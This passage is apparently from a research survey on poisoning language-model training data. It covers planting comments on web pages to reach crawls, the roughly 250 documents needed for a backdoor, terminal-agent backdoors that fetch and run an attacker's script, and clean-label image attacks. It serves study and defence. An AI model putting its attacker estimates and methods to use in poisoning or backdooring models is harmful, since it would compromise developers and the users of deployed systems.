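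### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a very small part of most corpora. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3. The comment attack that Graf and colleagues studied reaches the rest of the web. They estimated its inclusion probability with a method called HALFLIFE, which splits the probability into stages:

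$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}).$$

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after crawling and text extraction.

Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release. This share is $P(\text{injectable})$ for public comments. In their own copies of the pages with comment sections, they replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The text extractor from Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

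They then applied the Dolma 3 filters. Rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what remained. These multiply to 5.5%, so for the whole process

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

which is the 0.13% per page given earlier. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for the stages support the lower number.)

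Most of the loss at the filters seems to have little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, and survival did not rise significantly. This makes sense because the filters judge a whole page, and one comment is usually a small part of it. The 0.13% figure is an average over pages picked more or less at random, so an attacker who avoided pages that the filters would reject regardless of the comments, such as Polish pages at the English filter, would do better than average.

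Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of the pages in the crawl, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. The filters also remove most untouched pages, so an attacker who commented on every possible page would end up in more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. An attacker is unlikely to comment on all of them, though, so the figure describes the share of crawled pages open to comments rather than what an attacker would achieve.

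### From 250 documents back to web pages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. At 0.13% per page, getting that many into the corpus would take about

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000.$$

attempts. Only 3.4% of the pages have a comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments. That is a lot for a person typing by hand but not for an automated spam campaign.

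Some comment sections also require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without one. These totals are inconsistent with the sample of 181,857 pages, so it is safer to use only the ratio. An attacker who used only pages that need no account would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to find enough of them, but would post about the same number of comments.

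These numbers are averages. If each page succeeded or failed independently, the final count would typically be within about 16 of 250, and a few extra comments would make up for a shortfall. The larger risk to the attacker is that many pages fail together. If a developer drops comments during text extraction, as *RefinedGAW* did, nearly all 250 are lost at once.

HALFLIFE also leaves out obstacles such as spam filters and moderators, which a real site may have even if the saved page does not reveal them. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, because posting on real websites could have harmed the people who run and use them. The other stages of the estimate depend on a single open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

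### Why advertisements failed

An advertiser can pay to put text on thousands of sites without asking each owner, but that text is unlikely to reach Common Crawl, which saves pages without running their scripts. Advertising networks choose the advertisement only when a visitor's browser runs those scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements, and 92.9% of the slots held only an empty placeholder.

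Some crawlers run scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame, a separate page from another server whose text does not become part of the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was either topic suggestions from Google or stray code, and none of it came from advertisers. $P(\text{captured})$ is therefore close to zero for this route, however many slots the attacker buys.

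### What rewriting removes

Synthetic rewriting is meant to improve quality, but it can also act as another filter. Graf and colleagues tested it on pages that had already passed the other filters, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers to questions | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
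| Trigger strings attached to the harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Exact repetitions of a question | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it preserved false or harmful meanings too. It is much more useful against a backdoor that depends on an odd string of letters. If a developer paraphrased the whole corpus, an attacker would need roughly 285,000 pages instead of 190,000 to get 250 copies of a claim through, and nearly 2.8 million to get 250 copies of an exact trigger through.

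### Planted text in real crawls

Some opponents of AI already try to get bad text into training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that serve generated text to crawlers, either to slow the crawlers down or to spoil the training data. They looked for the output of eight public sites in Common Crawl and found it from three, with 564 distinct documents saved between January and June 2026. The other five had contributed nothing, for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers or limiting the number of requests. All three successful sites belonged to the tools' developers, who didn't need anyone else's permission to write to them.

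Zhang and colleagues then searched FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl. The two crawls they checked contained 36 pages from one of the sites, and one of these pages was in FineWeb. Their own reconstruction of the FineWeb filters had kept 3.0% of that site's pages, which predicts about one of the 36. The simulated pipeline was roughly right in this case, though a single page is weak evidence.

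A survival rate measured on one filtering pipeline may not apply to another. Text from a poisoning service called Poison Fountain survived the filters of C4, an older public corpus, 50.8% of the time. The rate was 13.0% for FineWeb and 0.1% for a third corpus, DCLM. The chance that the same text is included can therefore differ by a factor of about 500 depending on the corpus's filters.

None of these filters checks whether a text is true. Zhang and colleagues found errors, such as faulty logic or misused functions, in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain programs they inspected by hand. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. FineWeb's filters removed most of Poison Fountain's prose, but they removed a larger share of genuine technical documentation, which looks similar.

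### Small languages and known sources

An outsider who owns a popular website can publish as much as they like, so governments with their own news outlets are a useful comparison. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. Together, these outlets supplied 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. They supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages.

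The same amount of text makes up a much larger share of the crawled text in a language with few web pages. Graf and colleagues suspect that poisoning through comments is therefore a greater danger for people who train models in such languages, though they tested only English.

The mix of sources in a crawl can also change without an attack. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets rose from 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the jump after 2024 to publishers starting to block crawlers, which independent outlets did far more than government-controlled ones.

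A developer can respond by filtering on source and topic instead of writing quality. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers filtered their Russian-language data to remove state propaganda. They cite a French government investigation that exposed a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian material. This kind of filter suits text on sites the attacker runs, but it would do little about comments planted on ordinary sites that the developer has good reason to keep.

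## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

An attacker who can add text to a training corpus still has to add enough for the attack to work. That amount can be measured as a poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples or tokens that the attacker controls, or as a poison count, which is the absolute number of examples. For a single dataset, either can be calculated from the other, but a fixed rate and a fixed count imply very different amounts of poison as datasets grow. An attack that needs 0.1% of the data would require 5.93 billion tokens for a training set the size of Olmo 3's, while one that needs 250 documents would require the same 250 for a training set of any size.

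### Where the rate comes from

The rate is the older convention. In learning theory, the malicious-noise model of Michael Kearns and Ming Li lets an adversary choose each training example with some fixed probability. Robust statistics, which looks for estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are bad, has a similar model that goes back to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s. If $P$ is the distribution of clean data, $Q$ the attacker's distribution and $\varepsilon$ the contaminated share, the learner draws its examples from

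$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q.$$

In both models, a learner that collects ten times more data also collects ten times more bad data. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor but strange for a person posting comments, because the number of comments they post doesn't depend on how many pages a crawler visits.

The rate does suit attacks that aim to reduce a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training schedule. They measured perplexity on clean text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law in that share, $C\varepsilon^a$.

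The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. A simple argument predicts $a = 2$, because a small share of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the clean model is at the flat bottom of its error curve, where error rises with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues suggest that the measurements differ because the model learns much of what it knows from rare, extreme examples. In an idealised regression problem with such examples, which they solved exactly, $a$ is $q/(q+2)$ if the data grow in step with the number of parameters, and $2-2/q$ if the data far outnumber the parameters, where a larger $q$ means fewer extreme examples. With $q = 3$, a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 21 in the second, so even in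 this idealised problem the poisoning rate alone is not enough to predict the damage.

Some defences instead guarantee protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi divide the training set into many parts, train a separate classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. The part an example goes to depends only on that example, so adding one example can change only one classifier's vote. If 80 of 100 classifiers vote for one label and 20 for another, the attacker needs at least 30 examples to change the result. This defence is probably impractical for large language models because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data.

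### One token in a thousand

The first experiments on poisoned pretraining set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, and the attacker controlled 0.1% of them. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first fine-tuning on good answers and then training on pairs of better and worse answers.

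The experiments tested four attacks. In the denial-of-service attack, a trigger in the prompt makes the model answer with gibberish. After clean training, the poisoned models still did this for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. On prompts without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models. The second attack also used a trigger, which made the model repeat its prompt, including any private instructions it might contain. On models larger than 1 billion parameters, this attack leaked more than a handwritten attack on a clean model did. The third attack had no trigger and biased the model towards one product or one false fact. This bias also survived clean training. The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Clean training removed this effect, although the trigger still often made the output incoherent.

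The denial-of-service backdoor also survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. At 0.0001%, Zhang and colleagues no longer found a clear effect.

They argue that an attacker could realistically reach 0.1%. They multiply Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% figure for English Wikipedia by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier Olmo dataset, which gives about 0.27%. This estimate seems far too high, since the 6.5% is the chance that a single edit succeeds, not the share of the site that one attacker could rewrite. With Wikipedia's much smaller share of Dolma 3, the same calculation gives only about 0.004%.

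Every model trained on the same amount of data, so a fixed poisoning rate also meant a fixed number of poisoned tokens. These runs therefore can't show which of the two matters.

### 250 documents at every size

Holding the count fixed while the clean data grows separates them. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several other institutions trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for 72 models in total.

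The backdoor again caused denial of service. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, at which point the text is noticeably degraded.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model

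$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. The poisoned share differed by a factor of about 22 between the two models, but the attack worked about as well on both.

A "near-constant" number could still grow slowly. The researchers tested no numbers between 100 and 250, so the number needed could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to 250 for the largest. That would be a 2.5-fold rise while the data grew 22-fold, so the results rule out a fixed share of the training data over this range, but not slow growth. If growth that fast continued up to Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, the attacker would need a little over 600 documents. This is a guess based on the worst case the data allow, but it is still far below 0.1% of the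 training data.

Dilution with clean data seems to have only a weak effect on the attack on its own. The runs with half and double the data varied the amount of clean data fourfold without changing the model, and this made little difference to the attack. That is evidence against another possible explanation, which is that larger models tend to learn more from each example and that this could make up for their greater amount of clean data.

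The result is also consistent with the earlier work of Zhang and colleagues, who found a threshold somewhere between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens. The experiments on the 72 models place it between 168,000 and 420,000.

### How the poison is spread

A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the public Pythia family, halfway through its pretraining, and continued training it with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of the poisoning rate.

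One exception concerns batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each update to its parameters. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In another experiment, with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. An attacker whose documents end up scattered through a web crawl doesn't have this problem, so random placement may be close to ideal for the attack.

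That experiment also started from three points in pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. Four poisoned batches were enough each time, regardless of how much clean data had come before.

### What clean training removes

Clean data that comes after the poison matters more. When the researchers trained the Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 updates, the German backdoor slowly weakened. Every version had started with close to 100% success, but the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they had too few cases to explain why.

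In one run, further clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it. Clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept working for longer. This would make the backdoor harder to find by accident, so an attacker may have some reason to place the poison early in training.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much better. The researchers treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had backdoored through fine-tuning, 100 examples brought it below 30%. This test is fairly easy for the defender because the examples target the same behaviour that the attacker planted. Developers routinely train against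 harmful answers, but they are unlikely to train against a behaviour they have not thought of.

The 250-document result describes models straight out of pretraining, since none of those 72 models went through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The closest evidence on post-training is the denial-of-service backdoor that survived it with one million tokens of poisoned text, a little more than twice the volume of the 250 documents.

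### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service. With the German backdoor, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

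The dataset's size had a slight effect. The researchers fitted these results with an equation in which the number of poisoned examples required rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Under this equation, a hundredfold larger dataset requires about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80% success. The researchers warn that many other equations would fit about as well, so I would not put much weight on the exact form of this one.

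The developer's settings had a larger effect than the clean data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of the backdoor. An outsider usually controls neither setting, so a count measured under one training setup may be several times too high or too low for another.

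### Agents that run commands

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more dangerous one. Its models work as agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, and the backdoor makes them download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1% poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on good answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check. One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path that contains an AI company's name and may already be on the victim's machine.

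| Parameters | Ordinary string, within 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, within 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three runs, and the runs differed a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% within 32 tries. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger.

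The results look much more alarming when the attacker gets more tries. Hu and colleagues justify using 32 on the grounds that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, but the tries are not independent. If each had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed about 44% of the time, not 10.5%. The rare string seems to work fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest, so repeating the same request helps the attacker less than independent tries would.

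The wording of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. The results above come from documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. At the same poisoning rate of 0.1%, success with the ordinary string on the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2% when the poison instead consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant gives the command. This difference can't be explained by the number or rate of poisoned documents.

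### Fewer documents for the same agents

In the main runs every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so count and rate are tied together, as they were for Zhang and colleagues. The rise in success with model size is therefore a real effect of size, or at least not an effect of the amount of poison. Some additional runs gave each size its own amount of data. The results for the rare string, after all post-training, were:

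| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Rate | Success within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
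| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The attack failed completely with 250 documents, and it failed at all three sizes with the ordinary string. So 250 is not a general threshold for backdoors. These documents average only about 200 tokens, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but 2,500 of them contain more text than the 250 gibberish documents and still achieved only 1.4%.

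Success shows no pattern across the three rows with 50,000 documents, going from 0.6% to 20.8% and back to 0.8% as the models grow. Each row is a single run, and 20.8% is higher than the result of any of the three main runs at that size, even though those had more poison and a higher rate. Until someone repeats these runs several times, they can't show whether count or rate matters.

### Larger models that kept less

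Graf and colleagues also trained models to test the effect of planted comments in the training data. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and the researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement that favoured the chosen company. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%.

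A fixed rate means 20 times more poison for the largest model than for the smallest. This makes it possible to compare models that had similar amounts of poison at rates ten times apart:

| Smaller model | Shift in preference | Larger model | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, 0.26 million poisoned tokens (0.01%) | +9.5 points | 709 million, 0.28 million (0.001%) | +11.1 points |
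| 150 million, 0.6 million (0.01%) | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.52 million (0.001%) | +11.2 |
| 65 million, 2.6 million (0.1%) | +18.6 | 709 million, 2.8 million (0.01%) | +17.6 |
| 150 million, 6 million (0.1%) | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 5.2 million (0.01%) | +18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the shifts were within two points of each other. But at the same poisoning rate of 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest. So before post-training, the amount of poison predicts the effect better than the rate does, even for a preference with no trigger.

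After fine-tuning on clean data, the pattern reversed. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points, about 40% of the original. The two largest kept 0.9 and 2.6 points, less than 15% of their original shifts, although they had trained on far more poisoned data. In the agents, by contrast, larger models kept more of the backdoor.

The amount of poison can't explain this difference, because Graf and colleagues gave their larger models more poison and found less of it afterwards. The 32 tries can't explain it either, since the agents' success on a single try also rose with model size.

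The kind of behaviour planted is a better explanation. Clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which may directly change how a model compares two car makers, but it almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. This is at most part of the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of preference in models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that it survived fine-tuning. They used different fine-tuning data, though, which may have changed the models less.

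Variety may also matter. The poison in the agent experiments consisted of hundreds of thousands of different documents. Graf and colleagues used 40 short examples for each pair of companies, so at the highest rate their largest model must have trained on each one more than 20,000 times. A model can memorise 40 answers without learning anything general, and the poor results of the sample conversations in the agent experiments suggest that memorised answers don't survive post-training well. An experiment with varied prose about Citroën and Renault would test whether variety matters.

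### Describing the attacker

For backdoors and planted preferences, the absolute amount of poisoned data is a better starting point than the poisoning rate. It also more closely reflects the attacker's effort, since each document takes work to place and may not end up in the training data. For a general loss of quality, the rate is still the natural measure. A paper can easily report both, along with the size of the clean dataset.

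It should also report the length of the documents, because "250 documents" can mean different amounts of text. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If total text matters more than the number of documents, matching 250 gibberish documents would take about 8,400 comments, and the earlier estimate of 190,000 page attempts would become about 6.5 million. No experiment here varied length and number separately, so either figure could be closer to the truth.

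The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as Olmo 3 used. Commercial developers also add stages such as midtraining, and Hu and colleagues describe the effect on poison as unknown. Outside researchers can rarely afford pretraining runs at commercial scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large runs, at several rates, and check which ones remain at the end.

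## Control over labels, from label flipping to next-word prediction

An attacker who can poison many training examples may still not decide what the model should learn from each one. In supervised classification, a training example consists of an input and a label, which often come from different people. For example, a malware author can submit a program to the collection that a company uses to train its malware detector, but the company's engineers decide whether to label it harmful or benign.

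Other attackers can set labels but not inputs. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2015) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' reports. Anybody with an account can report a message wrongly.

### Changing only the labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not the inputs. *BadLabel* (2023) traces it to 2010 work in which Barreno and colleagues labeled harmless emails as spam. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) instead starts with *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), which attacked support vector machines. These classifiers place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side.

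Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the true labels, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the labels after the attack, and $L$ the largest number of flips. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{z} \; R(f_z) \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[z_i \neq y_i] \le L.$$

Here $f_z$ is the classifier trained on the altered labels, $R$ is its error, and the sum counts the flips. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large datasets. Xiao and colleagues therefore used approximate searches.

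On an artificial dataset of 200 examples, flipping 20 labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. In tests on five real datasets with 500 training examples each, attacks that flipped 20% of the labels brought the error on some datasets close to 50%, which is about as bad as guessing between two classes. With random flips, the error hardly reached 30%. However, a spammer with one email account can do much less than the attacker in these experiments, who knew the whole training set and the learning algorithm and could flip any label equally easily.

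In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov gave the attacker control over the input as well as the label. Their attack copies a handwritten digit, gives it the wrong label, and then gradually changes the image to do more damage. In the runs they present, adding one such image to 100 training examples raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling the image without altering it did much less harm.

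This method assumes that the attacker controls the labels, which Biggio and colleagues call an important practical limitation. A spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to label it spam.

### How a correct label can do harm

A clean-label attacker supplies training inputs and leaves the labelling to someone else. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed how such an attacker can make an image classifier misclassify one chosen picture without altering that picture. The classifier still works normally on others.

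The attack relies on the difference between how a picture looks and how a neural network represents it. The network turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those features. The attacker takes the target picture $t$ and an ordinary picture $b$ from another class, and looks for a poisoned picture

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2.$$

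The first term pulls the features of $p$ towards those of the target, while the second keeps the pixels of $p$ close to those of $b$. A larger $\beta$ makes $p$ look more like $b$.

For example, suppose a classifier uses one feature, and its training set has frogs at 0, 1 and 2 and aeroplanes at 8, 9 and 10. A support vector machine puts the boundary at 5, halfway between the nearest frog and the nearest aeroplane. The attacker's target is an aeroplane at 6 that is not in the training set, and the machine classifies it correctly. The attacker then alters a photograph of a frog so that its feature is 6.2 but it still looks like a frog to a person, and the annotator correctly labels it "frog". The boundary moves to 7.1, halfway between 6.2 and 8, so the machine now classifies the aeroplane at 6 as a frog.

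The attack depends on that honest label. If the annotator had called the altered picture an aeroplane, the boundary would have moved to 4.1, the midpoint between 2 and 6.2, and the target would have been safer than before.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested a network in which training changed only the last layer, a common way to adapt an existing network to a new task. They trained it on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture, and repeated this for 1,099 different targets. The attack succeeded every time, and average accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They warn that perfect success is not typical. The last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training examples, so it could fit any single picture, including the poisoned one.

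One picture was not enough when training changed all the layers. The network then learned better features for the poisoned frog, which in the example would move it from 6.2 back to the other frogs while the aeroplane stayed at 6. Shafahi and colleagues solved this by blending a faint copy of the target into 50 different pictures. Those pictures made up 0.1% of the training set in CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training images, and the attack worked about 60% of the time for one pair of classes.

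### Backdoors with correct labels

An ordinary image backdoor uses wrong labels. The attacker adds a trigger to pictures of various things and labels them all "bird", and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) found that 75 such pictures, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10's training set, were enough for a very effective attack.

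They then put the trigger only on correctly labelled images of the target class, such as real birds. This mostly failed. Even with the trigger on 1,250 pictures, a quarter of the class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The model could already recognise a bird by its appearance, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. An attacker who only adds a trigger to 50 correctly labelled dog photographs, as in the invented case used earlier to compare taxonomies, would probably fail for the same reason.

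Turner and colleagues solved this by making the birds harder to recognise. They altered each picture slightly to confuse a separate classifier, then added the trigger. The alteration was small enough that the pictures they inspected still matched their labels. With 75 of these pictures, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. With a fainter trigger, the attack needed about 300 pictures.

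*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states that clean-label backdoors generally need a higher poisoning rate than backdoors that change labels, and still succeed less often. Better attacks can reduce this disadvantage. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires the attacker to know only some representative examples of the target class.

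The attacker in Turner and colleagues' work could have used wrong labels but avoided them because they are easier to catch. When Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000 and inspected the 300 whose labels a clean classifier rated least likely, about 20 of the 300 were poisoned. The malware author in the earlier example cannot choose the labels. "Clean-label" can therefore describe either a limit on the attacker or a way to avoid detection, and a threat model should make clear which one applies. The difference matters to a defender considering hiring trusted annotators, who would prevent an attacker from using wrong labels but would not restrict one who never controlled the labels.

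### Whether the labeller cooperates

A clean-label attack works only if the labeller gives the altered example the label the attacker expects. Shafahi and colleagues argue that an unsuspecting person would almost certainly do so for most of their pictures. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tested this on Android apps, with the antivirus service VirusTotal as the labeller. The attacker tried to make a detector accept a particular malicious app by adding some of that app's features to benign apps and submitting them as training examples.

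The researchers built 19,632 altered apps and sent them to VirusTotal. For 7,785 of these, VirusTotal now labeled the original app malicious, although the older dataset listed it as benign. Of the other 11,847, 89% kept their benign label after the alteration.

In simulations with the same restriction on which features the attacker could change, the attack worked on 32% of targets, and successful attacks used 79 altered apps on average. If 89% of submissions are labelled benign, getting 79 benign labels would take about 89 submissions. An attacker who relied on the old labels would need about 147, because only 54% of all the altered apps were labelled benign. Either number is manageable, so the labeller is not much of an obstacle in this case. An attacker could also test the apps on a public antivirus service first and submit only those that pass. This is much harder to do when a company's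 own analysts label the apps.

Sometimes the labeller never looks at what the attacker changed. The same paper also attacked the tweet-based exploit predictor described earlier. Its labels depend on whether an exploit exists, so an attacker can post misleading tweets without changing them. But the attack worked on only 6% of targets, because the attacker could not change the other features.

### Training without annotators

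Labelling is expensive, and semi-supervised learning is one way to avoid most of it. The model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, using its own guesses as labels for the rest. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini described an attack that adds only unlabelled pictures. They form a chain that starts at a correctly labelled picture, such as one of a frog, and changes in small steps into the picture the attacker wants mislabelled. Because the training encourages similar pictures to get similar labels, the label "frog" spreads along the chain to that final picture. The attacker doesn't control labels in the usual sense but can predict how the model will label the chain.

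Contrastive training on images and captions also has no annotators. The model learns to give similar representations to an image and its caption, and different ones to images and captions that don't belong together. The caption serves as the label, and whoever publishes the image usually writes it. Carlini and Andreas Terzis attacked this kind of training in 2021 by planting images with misleading captions. The buyer of a lapsed domain can't write captions but, as an earlier section described, can choose images whose existing captions suit the attack.

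Some vision models are trained on images without labels. A common method takes two random crops of the same picture and teaches the model to represent them similarly. Aniruddha Saha and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by adding a small patch to unlabelled pictures of one category, so that the model learns to associate the patch with that category. When the developer later trains a classifier on the model's representations, the patch can make it assign other pictures to the attacker's category, even if the classifier's training pictures are clean and correctly labelled. The attacker links the patch to the category without controlling any labels, by choosing which pictures to patch.

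### Writing both the input and its target

Language model pretraining merges the two kinds of control almost completely. For a text of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, training adjusts the parameters $w$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{i=2}^{T} \log p_w(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Each term in the loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. Every token after the first is a target once, and then part of the input for every later token. A document of 1,000 tokens contains 999 input-target pairs, and the attacker chooses both the inputs and the targets.

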